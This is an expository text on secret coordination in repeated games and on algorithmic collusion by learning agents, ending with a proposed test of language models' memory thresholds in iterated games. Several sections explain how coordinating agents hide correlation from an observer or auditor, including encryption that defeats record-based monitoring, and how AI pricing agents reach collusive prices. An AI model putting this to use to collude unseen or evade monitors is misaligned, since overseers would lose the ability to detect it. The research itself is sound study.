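If two players toss fair coins independently, both coins show heads a quarter of the time and both show tails equally often. The third player then loses an average of 1/4 of a point per round, whatever it does. Biased coins can't increase this loss, because if the two show heads with probabilities p and q, the third player can limit its average loss to the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q), which is never above 1/4. But if their coins always match, and heads and tails are equally likely, the third player loses a point half the time. Its punishment level is therefore −1/4 against independent opponents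 and −1/2 against fully correlated ones.

A third player that remembers the whole game can always get at least −1/4. The other two choose their strategies independently, so only the history of play can link their later moves. Once the third player takes that history into account, its opponents' next moves are independent of each other.

Two players can again coordinate secretly if the third forgets past rounds. Suppose player 1 picks a side at random once and shows it in every round, while player 2 copies player 1's previous move. From round 2 onwards their coins always match. A third player that remembers the last round can predict the side and never loses after round 1. Without memory, it sees both heads and both tails as equally likely, and loses 1/2 on average.

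In what follows, the observer is the third player and the coordinators are the other two.

### Measuring correlation

Mutual information measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. For two coins X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y),

where H is entropy, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two independent fair coins have 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits of mutual information. If the coins always match, the pair has only one bit of entropy, so the mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit.

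Two fair coins that match with probability w have 1 − H(w) bits of mutual information, where H(w) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability w. The observer loses w/2 per round against them, and no other pair of coins with the same mutual information makes it lose more.

| How often the coordinators' coins match | Mutual information (bits) | Observer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
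| 50% | 0 | −0.25 |
| 60% | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| 70% | 0.12 | −0.35 |
| 80% | 0.28 | −0.40 |
| 90% | 0.53 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | −0.50 |

The extra loss grows fastest when correlation is low. With only 0.03 bits of correlation, the coordinators cause a fifth of the extra loss that full correlation would cause.

### How far ahead the observer must be

Lehrer (1994), in *Finitely Many Players with Bounded Recall in Infinitely Repeated Games*, asked whether players could use differences in what they remember to correlate their actions. His 1988 work implied that if no opponent has a longer recall than the observer, the opponents can't push the observer's payoff below the fully correlated level, which is −1/2 in the example. An observer with a much shorter recall can be pushed lower, because opponents who could foresee its moves would match its coin every time and take a full point per round.

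According to Bavly and Peretz, an observer with exponentially longer recall than the coordinators can secure a payoff of at least −1/4, and with a large enough exponential advantage it can predict the coordinators and lose nothing. Before their paper, theorists knew of no smaller advantage that would guarantee −1/4.

*Online concealed correlation and bounded rationality* (Bavly and Neyman, 2014) shows that the observer must also consider players other than those whose moves are correlated. Players with the most memory can coordinate the actions of those with the least during play, and an opponent with an intermediate amount can't detect the correlation. This lowers the payoff that the opponent can defend. The result holds for both limited recall and finite automata. An observer who remembers far more than two suspicious players may therefore still be at risk from a third whose own moves look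 innocent. Mailath and Olszewski, in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, also note that players with long recall can correlate either their own actions or those of others.

Peretz's *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) concerns two agents who want an observer to believe that each round is a fresh draw from some joint distribution. For agents with long recall, the paper gives the exact condition on their recall, the observer's recall and the distribution under which they can succeed. In three-person matching pennies, agents who recall k rounds can make their moves look very close to fully matched coin flips to an observer who only watches and recalls the last m rounds, as long as m is less than 2k.

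Peretz showed that for any fixed multiple, there is a game in which an observer with that memory advantage can secure hardly more than the fully correlated level. One can make such a game from any three-player game by giving player 1 enough duplicates of one action. The duplicates have the same effect on payoffs, but the players can tell them apart.

Bavly and Peretz then proved that an observer has enough memory against secret coordination if its memory grows faster than any fixed multiple of the coordinators' memory. For example, if the coordinators recall k rounds and the observer recalls k², the observer's punishment level approaches −1/4 as k grows.

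| Observer's recall, when the coordinators recall k rounds | Observer's punishment level for large k |
|---|---|
| k | Between −1/2 and −1/4, exact value unknown |
| A fixed multiple of k | At most −1/4, with a lower limit that depends on the multiple |
| k² | −1/4 |
| Exponential in k, with a large enough exponent | 0 |

The first row, where all three players have the same recall, is still an open problem. Bavly and Peretz do not know whether the level approaches a single value as k grows.

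### The bound in numbers

Bavly and Peretz bound the mutual information between the coordinators' actions, averaged over rounds and given what the observer remembers. It is at most

2 ln |A| × k/m,

where k is the coordinators' recall, m is the observer's and |A| is the number of possible outcomes of a round. Three players with two actions each have eight possible outcomes, so in the example the bound is 2 ln 8 × k/m, or about 4.16 k/m. The natural logarithm gives this in nats, and dividing by ln 2 converts it to exactly 6k/m bits.

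| Observer's recall ÷ coordinators' recall | Most mutual information per round (bits) | Observer's guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 0.6 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 0.06 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | −0.27 |

At a ratio of 6 or less, the bound allows full correlation and so gives no protection. The observer needs a ratio of about 50 to limit its loss to 0.35 per round, about 210 to limit it to 0.30, and about 5,200 to limit it to 0.26. At high ratios, halving the part of the loss above 1/4 takes four times as much recall.

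These figures hold only for long recall. For any margin, the observer can secure the figure in the table minus that margin once recall is long enough. The figures are also worst cases, since Bavly and Peretz do not show that coordinators can inflict losses this large. The paper's simpler formula, −1/4 − 2√(ln 8 × k/m), is much weaker. It gives no protection until the ratio reaches about 133, and at 1,000 it guarantees only −0.34.

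The bound also limits which arrangements can be equilibria. Suppose the players settle into a pattern that gives the observer −0.4 per round. The observer will accept this only if the others can threaten it with a worse payoff, which they can't do once its recall is more than about 22 times theirs.

The ratio of 6 holds for any number of actions, so it applies to three sellers with fifteen prices each as well as to three players with coins. If each of the three players has a actions, there are a³ possible outcomes and the bound is 6 log₂ a × k/m bits. Two players' actions can share at most log₂ a bits, so the bound still allows full correlation when m/k is 6 or less.

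Duplicate actions raise the requirement because they increase |A| without changing how much correlation the coordinators need. If player 1 has N actions in three-person matching pennies, counting duplicates of heads and tails, the bound becomes 2 log₂(4N) × k/m bits. To hold an observer with ten times their recall close to −1/2, the coordinators would need N to be at least about 8. If the observer had a hundred times their recall, N would have to be about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion. A fixed multiple of the coordinators' recall can therefore protect an observer well in a game with few actions, even though Peretz's theorem rules out a multiple that works in every game.

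With more than two coordinators, total correlation replaces mutual information as the measure of coordination. It is the sum of the coordinators' separate entropies minus the entropy of their joint action. If there are n players, including the observer, with two actions each, the bound is n(n − 1) × k/m bits, where k is the longest recall among the coordinators. For ten coordinators and an observer, this is 110 k/m. Ten fair coins that always match have a total correlation of nine bits, so the observer's recall must be more than twelve times the coordinators' before the bound rules out full correlation.

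For finite automata, memory is measured by the logarithm of the number of states instead of by recall. If each coordinator has 1,000 states and the observer needs 100 times as much memory as a coordinator, the observer needs 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, states. That is still only about 125 bytes of memory.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats correlation as a limited supply that the coordinators use up as the observer watches. They choose their strategies independently, so at any later point their plans can be linked only through the last k rounds, which both remember. In the example, k rounds have 8ᵏ possible records, so this shared memory holds at most 3k bits.

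The record can link the two plans in two ways. Both plans depend on it directly, which accounts for up to 3k bits of mutual information. The record may also depend on both strategies. In that case, knowing the record makes one strategy informative about the other, which adds up to another 3k bits. The two plans therefore have at most 6k bits of mutual information.

Whenever the coordinators' actions are correlated during a block of m rounds, the observer learns something from those actions about how their plans are linked. Bavly and Peretz prove that the mutual information of the actions, added up over the block, can't exceed the mutual information of the plans, so it averages at most 6k/m bits per round.

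This would complete the proof if the coordinators' plans were fixed at the start of the block and the observer always knew where a block began. But the coordinators also see the observer's moves, and if those moves revealed what it had worked out, they might use that information to correlate again. The observer also can't tell how long the game has lasted, and the link between the coordinators' strategies and their recent memory may differ from one block to the next.

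Bavly and Peretz deal with this by imagining a two-player game that lasts one block. Bob plays for the observer and Alice for the coordinators. Alice sees which strategies the coordinators have drawn and can then choose the last k rounds that suit her best. Even so, the two continuation plans share at most 6k bits. Because the game is zero-sum, Bob has one randomized plan that works against every choice Alice can make. The observer draws m² independent copies of this plan before the game, plays them in successive blocks and then starts again.

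To follow this schedule, the observer must know its place in it, so it uses some of its own moves as markers that it can later read back from its record of recent rounds. The guarantee needs long recall because the proof's upper bound on the loss from these markers grows as recall shortens. The bound is about 0.02 per round for an observer that recalls 10,000 rounds, but about 0.39 for one that recalls 100. The larger figure exceeds the whole difference between −1/4 and −1/2, so the proof guarantees nothing useful for an observer that recalls only 100 rounds, although a better method might.

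### What the theorem means for oversight

The observer in these results is a participant defending its own payoff. It can limit its losses without establishing that the others are coordinating, so the bound does not measure how long a record an auditor would need to prove coordination. An auditor that only watches also has no moves of its own in which to store information, though it may have other ways to store it.

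The guarantee of nearly −1/4 assumes that the observer knows the distribution from which the coordinators draw their strategies, but not which ones they drew. Without this knowledge, the observer could toss a fair coin in a single round, but that secures only −1/2 against two players who both show heads. Over many rounds it could try to learn how they behave, but the theorem does not cover how much memory that would take.

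The theorem also does not apply if the coordinators agree on their strategies beforehand. For example, two copies of a program that start with the same random seed do not choose independently. Their plans can share far more than 6k bits from the start, and they may be able to stay correlated for a number of rounds exponential in their recall. The same problem arises if the coordinators can send each other messages outside the game.

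If the coordinators can tell which round it is, the observer must be able to as well. The bound still holds when every player's moves can depend on the round. But Bavly and Peretz point out that if only the coordinators know the round, even a fixed sequence of moves can look random to the observer. Making new random choices during play does not help the coordinators get around the bound.

The assumption that the observer sees every action is perhaps the hardest to meet in practice. If both coordinators see a move that the observer misses, they share a secret that a longer record of the moves the observer did see may not reveal. Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, work out the payoff a team can guarantee itself in a class of such games. The team has to trade off its current payoff against creating signals that it can use to correlate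 later. A related paper, *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring: The Need for Nonstationary Strategies*, describes the resulting payoff as a weighted average of the payoffs from two strategies, one that gathers shared information and one that uses it.

### When the coordinators can use encryption

Bavly and Peretz limit the players' memory but not their computing power, so the observer may use the best response to the coordinators however long it takes to compute. The result changes when computing power is realistically limited.

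Gossner (1998), in *Repeated games played by cryptographically sophisticated players*, studied players who can communicate publicly and carry out only feasible computations. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, he proved a folk theorem in which each player's punishment level is the one the other players could impose by fully correlating their actions. The punishers can coordinate in ways their target can't foresee, even though the target hears their public messages.

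Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, obtain this level of punishment without any messages. Their players are programs that can toss coins, keep private notes between rounds and take a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the game and the number of rounds. They assume that secure public-key encryption exists, which lets people who have never met communicate privately over an open channel. Players who want to punish a deviator can then establish a shared secret through their moves alone, even though the deviator sees every move. They can use it to hold the deviator's payoff to within a negligible amount of the fully correlated level. In three-person matching pennies, this lowers the payoff from −1/4 to about −1/2.

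A longer memory does not help the observer here. A complete record of play may contain enough information to determine the secret, but under the encryption assumption no feasible computation can recover the secret from it. The ratio k/m therefore gives no assurance against coordinators who can encrypt, unless the observer has the computing power to break their encryption.

Halpern and colleagues credit Gossner with an earlier result of this kind, without communication, for three players who do not discount the future. Their own theorem covers any fixed number of players and allows discounting. They also prove a version with credible threats, meaning that carrying out the punishment is close to a best reply for programs with the same computing limits.

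In 2010, Christian Borgs and colleagues showed that finding an equilibrium is generally intractable in repeated games with three or more players. In their model, players could not carry the results of computations from one round to the next. Halpern and colleagues let players remember a few earlier coin tosses and considered only deviations that a player could feasibly compute, which makes an approximate equilibrium easy to find. The coordinators need little memory for this, but it must be private, because an observer that could read their notes would also have the secret.

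## Checking whether learning agents reach such strategies

A strategy with only two states can sustain cooperation, but an agent that learns by trial and error may never find one. It may settle on permanent defection, or reach high prices in a way that needs no memory.

### How a Q-learner uses memory

Write Q(s, a) for a Q-learner's estimate of the value of action a in state s. After each round the learner revises the estimate for the state it was in and the action it took:

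new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [payoff + δ × highest Q in the next state]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to the latest round. The bracket adds what the agent has just earned to the discounted value of the most it expects to earn from its new state onward. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, the agent picks an action at random instead of the one with the highest estimate.

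When an agent remembers one round, its state is the last pair of actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this gives four states, eight estimates and sixteen possible strategies, including grim trigger and tit for tat.

Memory lets the agent learn that defecting has consequences. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, the learning rate α is 0.1 and both players have been cooperating, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 if it continues. The agent also values defecting at 20. It defects once, earns 3 and reaches a state where its best estimate is only 10, because the other player punishes there. The reward plus the discounted future value is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12, so the estimate for defecting falls from 20 to 19.2, below the estimate for cooperating.

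An agent without memory has a single state and returns to that state whatever it does. The future term in the bracket is therefore the same for every action, so the agent compares actions only by their immediate payoffs. It can't connect a low payoff in one period with its own defection in the period before.

### The experiment by Calvano and colleagues

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that Q-learners can learn punishing strategies without being programmed to collude. They put two Q-learning sellers in the fifteen-price market described earlier. Each seller remembered one round, which gave it 225 states, and the two couldn't communicate. The sellers took about a million rounds to settle. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, put the typical collusion index at roughly 0.7.

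The sellers might have charged high prices only because they had not learned that undercutting is profitable. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until learning had ended, forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, and then let both strategies run. As Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) summarize in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, the other seller lowers its price too, and prices then climb slowly back. This is a temporary punishment followed by forgiveness, and the sellers carried it out while remembering only the previous round. They could spread it over several rounds because each pair of prices on the way back up was a different state, so the previous round's prices indicated how far the recovery had gone.

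### High prices without memory

Q-learners with no memory can also cooperate, even though defecting earns more in every round. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) traces this to a link between the learners' estimates, which it calls spontaneous coupling.

Suppose both learners prefer to cooperate. Each occasionally tries defecting, earns 3 and raises its estimate for defection. Eventually one switches to defecting, and the other soon follows because cooperating now earns it −1. Both then earn 0, so their estimates for defection drop quickly. They seldom try cooperating during this phase, so their estimates for cooperation stay close to what they were when both cooperated. Both then go back to cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

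The cycle depends on infrequent exploration. Banchio and Mantegazza analyze a family of prisoner's dilemmas in which each player may put $2 into a pool that grows by a factor g and is then split equally. For two players who start with identical estimates and make very small updates, cooperation can persist only if the exploration rate is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

The prisoner's dilemma used so far is the case g = 1.5 with the payoffs rescaled, and its threshold is about 42 per cent. Researchers usually set exploration at 10 per cent or less. At 10 per cent, Banchio and Mantegazza's formula implies that the players prefer cooperating about 97 per cent of the time. Some starting estimates still lead to permanent defection, so a low exploration rate makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In simulations, learners with different starting estimates go through similar cycles.

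The cooperation disappears if the learners update their estimates for all actions after every round, by calculating what each action would have earned against the other player's actual move. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that such learners find the dominant strategy. They apply a related result to a market that John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes had simulated, in which each unit costs 2 to make, the cheaper seller takes all the customers, and there are 100 possible prices up to 10. Learners that update their estimates for every price can settle only at about 2.03 or 2.13, the two competitive equilibria on that grid. Learners that update only the estimate for the price they charged can stay well above that. Better feedback therefore removes this kind of cooperation, but limiting memory would not.

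High prices can also arise when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other draws its price from the same distribution every round. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that both sellers can then earn a constant share of monopoly revenue. For example, they can do so in a market with no production costs where the cheaper seller takes all the demand and the monopoly price is 1, even though competition would drive the price close to 0.

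Suppose the second seller randomizes its price so that it is above p with probability 1/(ep) for any p between 1/e and 1, where e is about 2.718. The learner then earns about 1/e, or 0.37, at any price in that range. If the second seller shifts its distribution slightly towards high prices, the learner does best by pricing just below 1. The learner then sells in 37 per cent of rounds at almost the monopoly price, and the second seller makes the remaining sales at an average price of 0.58. Buyers pay 2/e, or about 0.74, on average. The constants that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove are small, but their numerical results suggest that buyers pay at least this much when the second seller chooses its distribution well.

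The second seller needs only one state and a source of random numbers. It never reacts to the learner, so it can't make threats. Yet if the learner also avoids swap regret, the second seller can draw its prices from a fixed distribution such that neither seller would gain by changing its algorithm. The sellers' roles must differ, because prices become competitive when both use algorithms without swap regret.

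### Collusion or failed learning

Economists disagree about whether to call these outcomes collusion. Calvano and colleagues use Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires a scheme of reward and punishment. Their own sellers meet that definition, but memoryless learners do not.

Banchio and Mantegazza nevertheless call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion. They argue that an outsider could not tell its outcomes from those of a cartel that observes its members imperfectly and punishes suspected cheating.

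Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, draw the opposite conclusion from a similar resemblance. Their two firms care only about current profit, and each estimates how its rival's price varies with its own. Random shocks occasionally push both prices in the same direction for a while. Each firm then infers that its rival will match an increase, so it raises its price, and the rival's simultaneous increase seems to confirm the inference. Prices climb to around the cartel level and later drift back down as the correlation fades. The price record looks like a cartel interrupted by price wars, though neither firm punishes the other. Cho and Williams conclude that a joint price rise is not evidence of collusion without other evidence, such as inside information about the algorithms.

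Arunachaleswaran and colleagues object to the assumption that high prices without threats must come from a failure to optimize. They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to be wider, because both sellers in their equilibrium do as well as they can.

Learners with memory can also end at high prices without using that memory to punish. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) study Q-learners that remember the last round and explore only for a limited time. If all their estimates start at zero and they charge the same high price throughout the exploration phase, they never learn that undercutting is profitable and keep that price for good. Chica and colleagues prove that this happens with positive probability, but their lower bound counts only this one path, so it doesn't indicate how often learners get stuck. The same argument applies to the competitive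 price. *Learning to Charge More* also identifies tables of estimates that produce grim trigger, which can be an equilibrium, and others that produce "naive collusion", in which a firm keeps its price high without punishing anyone. Naive collusion is generally not an equilibrium.

How much memory tacit coordination requires depends on the mechanism that sustains it. Taking away the sellers' memory of past prices would end an arrangement that depends on punishment, but it would not end spontaneous coupling or stop a seller from using a fixed distribution of prices. Knowing what an agent can remember is therefore not enough to identify the mechanism. Researchers can identify it by forcing a price cut, provided the strategies no longer change during the test.

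### Reaching cooperation with one round of memory

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that learners with one round of memory can move from permanent defection to win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), a strategy that punishes defection. It cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. After a lone defection, both players defect once and then cooperate again, which is the two-state, one-round punishment counted earlier.

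Permanent defection and grim trigger are the only other strategies that two identical learners of this kind can settle on. Tit for tat is not among them, which fits the earlier point that a self-interested player would not carry out its threat to punish defection.

The proof needs suitable starting estimates. Suppose δ is 0.6 and the learners begin by defecting in every state. Their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must start between 0 and 1.875, and their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 1.875 and 5. Without exploration, learning then goes through three phases:

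1. Both players defect and earn 0, so their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, they cooperate.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. Their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls towards 1.875, the value of continuing to alternate. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, they cooperate there too.
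3. They now cooperate in every round, and the estimate for doing so rises towards 5, the value of permanent cooperation.

Both players in this model use the same table of estimates, so without exploration they always make the same move and never experience a round in which only one of them defects. Their strategy includes punishment because they started out defecting in every situation, not because they learned that punishment deters defection.

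Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to learners that explore, which reach a cooperative strategy with high probability if the learning and exploration rates are small enough. In simulations of an easier prisoner's dilemma, with g = 1.8, cooperation disappeared when the exploration rate reached 0.2. Learners that used a neural network instead of a table also learned win-stay, lose-shift, after about 6,000 rounds of training. The main restriction is still that the learners share one table, since competing firms would normally keep separate ones. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which learners with separate tables still cooperate most of the time, while switching among several strategies.

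### Staying there while exploration continues

A firm in a changing market may want its algorithm to keep exploring, and such an algorithm never settles permanently on one strategy. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure the share of time that learners spend on each strategy. They consider a strategy fragile if, in some state, the estimated value of the preferred action is only slightly higher than that of the other action, because a few unusual rounds can then change which action is preferred.

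Write T for the payoff of a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. By this measure, win-stay, lose-shift is more robust than permanent defection if the discount factor is above

2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) − ε(R + T − P − S)]}.

In the prisoner's dilemma used here, this threshold is 1 with no exploration and 1.31 with an exploration rate of 10 per cent. No discount factor is that high, so the formula predicts that the learners will mostly defect however patient they are. If mutual cooperation paid 2.6 instead of 2, a discount factor above 0.69 would be enough at the same exploration rate. With no exploration, win-stay, lose-shift would be an equilibrium in that game at discount factors of about 0.15 or more. Learners may therefore need to be far more patient to keep cooperating than they would need to be for cooperation to be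 an equilibrium.

Meylahn and Schäfer derived the formula by a heuristic argument and tested it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning parameters, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a constant prediction scores at most 0.5. The tests covered exploration rates from 10 to 20 per cent and discount factors from 0.55 to 0.85.

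Grim trigger was almost absent from the simulations, where a single exploratory defection permanently ends cooperation between agents using it. Although it needs the least patience in theory, it is therefore a poor predictor of what these learners do.

One round of memory may even reduce cooperation. At an exploration rate of 10 per cent, Banchio and Mantegazza's formula predicts that memoryless learners will prefer cooperation 97 per cent of the time in a game where Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts mostly defection for learners with one round of memory. The comparison is loose because the memoryless formula assumes identical starting estimates and very small updates.

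### When longer recall raises collusion

Under a different learning rule, more recall never makes the expected outcome less collusive. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies players who test their beliefs about one another's strategies. Each player keeps its strategy fixed for a long block of rounds, choosing actions close to the best reply to its beliefs. It may then test those beliefs statistically against what it observed. If the beliefs fail, it draws new ones at random. If they pass, it usually keeps them but sometimes draws new ones anyway.

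The probability of this last step depends on the player's expected discounted payoff, V. In the simplest version it is ξ^V, where ξ is a small number. If ξ is 0.01, a player that expects a payoff of 1 abandons sound beliefs once in a hundred tests, and a player that expects 2 does so once in ten thousand. The player with the lowest expected payoff is therefore the most likely to disrupt an arrangement. As ξ approaches zero, the players spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that give the worst-off player as much as possible.

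A player that recalls one more round can ignore it, so every arrangement available with shorter recall is still available with longer recall. If a rule selects the arrangement with the highest minimum payoff, longer recall therefore can't lower that minimum. It may leave the minimum unchanged, which is why the theorem is that recall "weakly" increases it.

Wang and Wu apply this to firms that choose quantities instead of prices and see a noisy public record of past output. They measure collusion by the profit of the worst-off firm. The monotonic result holds exactly for the profit firms expect given their beliefs, but actual profit may fall slightly when recall grows. This possible drop shrinks as the tests allow less error in the beliefs.

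They also prove that some collusion is inevitable if the firms are patient enough, the record is accurate enough and recall is long enough. Their proof requires firms to recall L rounds, where L times the loss from each punished round exceeds the largest gain from a single deviation. The same calculation determined the length of a punishment earlier. For identical firms, profits can come arbitrarily close to the monopoly level.

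The assumptions are demanding. The players know how payoffs depend on everyone's actions, they observe enough to tell strategies apart, and their tests almost never give wrong results. They also start and end their blocks together and restart the game repeatedly to gather data. The comparison between recall lengths holds the discount factor and the other learning settings fixed, and it concerns the long run, when exploration is very rare. Wang and Wu acknowledge that the method is hard to scale because the number of histories grows with recall.

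### Why memory is not enough without foresight

Some learners become competitive no matter how much they remember. Nisan and Zerah study algorithms they call domination-avoiding, which almost never choose an action if another would have earned more in nearly every round so far. Many standard methods are domination-avoiding, including every algorithm without swap regret and common versions of multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards the actions that have earned the most.

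Two such sellers push each other's prices down in the kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. The highest price earns less than a slightly lower one whatever the rival charges, so both sellers stop using it. The next-highest price then earns less than a lower one against every remaining price, so they drop that too. The same process removes prices that are too low. Nisan and Zerah prove that in almost every round both sellers charge within two grid steps of the competitive price.

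Giving the sellers memory doesn't change this. A seller could run a separate copy of its algorithm for each of the 225 possible pairs of last prices, and the combined algorithm would still avoid dominated actions. It has enough states for a punishing strategy, but it scores each price by the profit earned in the same round. A Q-learner also counts the value of the state the price leads to, so it can learn to give up profit now to avoid a price war.

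The theorem requires both sellers to learn in this way. It therefore doesn't cover the market that Arunachaleswaran and colleagues study, where the seller with the fixed distribution keeps using prices that a domination-avoiding algorithm would abandon. It also isn't enough for both sellers to have no regret in the ordinary sense. Nisan and Zerah construct no-regret learners that reach arbitrarily high prices against each other in a market where customers must buy from one of the two sellers.

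### How recall slows learning

A longer recall can make a tabular learner much slower. With k prices, n sellers and a recall of m rounds, each seller's table has k^(nm + 1) estimates. For two sellers and fifteen prices, each extra round of recall multiplies the table's size by 225.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, illustrates how much learning is needed by supposing that a learner has to visit each estimate 20 times on average. The table below extends this calculation to other lengths of recall.

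| Recall (rounds) | States | Estimates | Rounds for 20 visits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 | 300 |
| 1 | 225 | 3,375 | 67,500 |
| 2 | 50,625 | 759,375 | 15.2 million |
| 3 | 11.4 million | 171 million | 3.4 billion |

Actual learning takes longer than this. While a rival sets prices at random, it doesn't respond to price cuts, so a seller can't learn that cuts are punished. The sellers must therefore spend much of their time using what they have learned, which is why Calvano and colleagues' sellers needed about a million rounds instead of 67,500. If prices change once an hour, a million rounds is about 114 years. Sellers that remember two rounds would need more than 1,700 years, even at 20 visits per estimate.

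Margins appear to rise faster in real markets. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors also adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one station did. Margins alone don't show whether the algorithms punished price cuts, but an algorithm that needs a century to fill its table is too slow to have caused the increase.

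With neural networks, an agent doesn't have to fill in a table with a separate estimate for each price. Frick uses a method called soft actor-critic, in which one network estimates the value of each price given recent prices, and another learns which price to charge. A sale at one price also changes the first network's estimates for nearby prices. The method explores more where the estimates are uncertain, and it allows continuous prices.

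Discounting is another difference. With a discount factor of 0.99 per half hour, a payoff a year away is worth practically nothing, but discount factors much closer to 1 cause numerical problems for a Q-learner. Frick's sellers maximize average profit instead, so they resemble the perfectly patient players in the theory.

These sellers could reach collusive prices within 50,000 rounds, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36 per cent of cases, they had learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. In the other cases, such a cut usually raised profits, but typically by only hundredths of a per cent. Frick warns that such algorithms are not generally guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, or even a stable and useful strategy.

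When an agent uses a neural network, its learning time depends less on the number of states. Continuous prices allow infinitely many histories of even one round, but the agent doesn't have to visit them all.

### What strategy size and the learning rule each determine

Agents that coordinate through punishment need at least enough memory to carry out the punishment strategy, whatever algorithm they use. The learning rule determines whether agents with that much memory will use it to punish. In Nisan and Zerah's market, no amount of memory is enough to make a domination-avoiding learner do so. Q-learners have the necessary foresight, but whether they settle on punishment depends on their starting estimates and how much they explore.

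The learning rule also limits how much recall an agent can use in the time it has. Suppose a tabular learner has 100,000 rounds of experience and needs 20 visits to each estimate. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could fill a table for a recall of five rounds, which takes 40,960 rounds of play, but not six, which takes 163,840. In the fifteen-price market, it could fill a table for only one round of recall. A seller with storage for a thousand rounds might still learn nothing useful about most two-round histories. A neural network may get further with the same experience, so finding its limit requires testing that network.

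High prices that don't depend on punishment require no minimum recall. For memoryless Q-learners in the prisoner's dilemma, Banchio and Mantegazza find a threshold in the exploration rate instead, which is about 42 per cent with the payoffs used here. They also prove that learners that update their value estimates for every action settle on defection.

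## Designing a test that finds the threshold

Researchers can't read a language model's strategy from a table, as they can with a Q-learner, so they have to estimate its memory threshold from how it plays a repeated game. They do this by limiting its memory to different degrees and finding the smallest amount at which it coordinates.

### Fixing the game, the outcome and the cut-off

The threshold depends on the payoffs, the number of players and how the game ends, so researchers have to settle these first. A random ending avoids the unravelling that a known last round can cause. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) gave each match a fixed chance of ending after every round (10, 25 or 75 per cent, depending on the tournament) and told the models what it was. A 10 per cent chance of ending corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9, far above the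 one third that grim trigger needs in the prisoner's dilemma used here.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), every match lasts thirty rounds, but the prompt mentions only a good chance of another round. This keeps matches equally long but leaves it unclear how patient the model should be.

The game must also require enough memory. Two states are enough for mutual cooperation, so achieving it doesn't distinguish an agent with three states from one with three hundred. An unequal split that repeats every ten rounds would test for about eleven states.

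A match might count as coordinated if both players cooperate in at least 80 per cent of the rounds after the tenth. The threshold could then be the smallest memory at which more than half of matches qualify. In a market, the criterion for coordination could be a collusion index above 0.5. Researchers should choose these cut-offs before seeing the results, because different cut-offs can give different thresholds.

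### Forcing a deviation

Two agents can earn the cooperative payoff without responding to each other at all. The test therefore also needs evidence that each agent's play depends on what the other does. Calvano and colleagues obtained it by forcing one of their sellers to cut its price, and a similar procedure works in the prisoner's dilemma:

1. Let the agent play a scripted partner that cooperates, until both have cooperated for ten rounds.
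2. Have the partner defect.
3. Have the partner follow a fixed script for several more rounds, and record whether the agent defects, for how long, and whether it goes back to cooperating.
4. Play the same number of matches without the defection, and compare the agent's moves in the same rounds.

Without the fourth step, a researcher could mistake an agent that defects now and then for one that punishes.

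Identifying the agent's response takes more than one script. In the table, the partner defects once or twice in a row and then cooperates. The entries are the agent's moves in the three rounds after the first defection, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Agent's strategy | States | Partner defects once | Partner defects twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | C C C | C C C |
| Tit for tat | 2 | D C C | D D C |
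| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | D D D | D C C |
| Two-round punishment | 3 | D D C | D D C |
| Grim trigger | 2 | D D D | D D D |

If a partner defects once and then goes back to cooperating, win-stay, lose-shift keeps defecting, just as grim trigger does. The second script separates them, and together the two scripts distinguish all five strategies.

Scripted partners also make models easier to compare. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) points out that every model then faces the same behaviour, so differences between models can't come from opponents that adapted. To test whether two real agents can repair their cooperation, a researcher can instead override a single move by one agent and let both continue.

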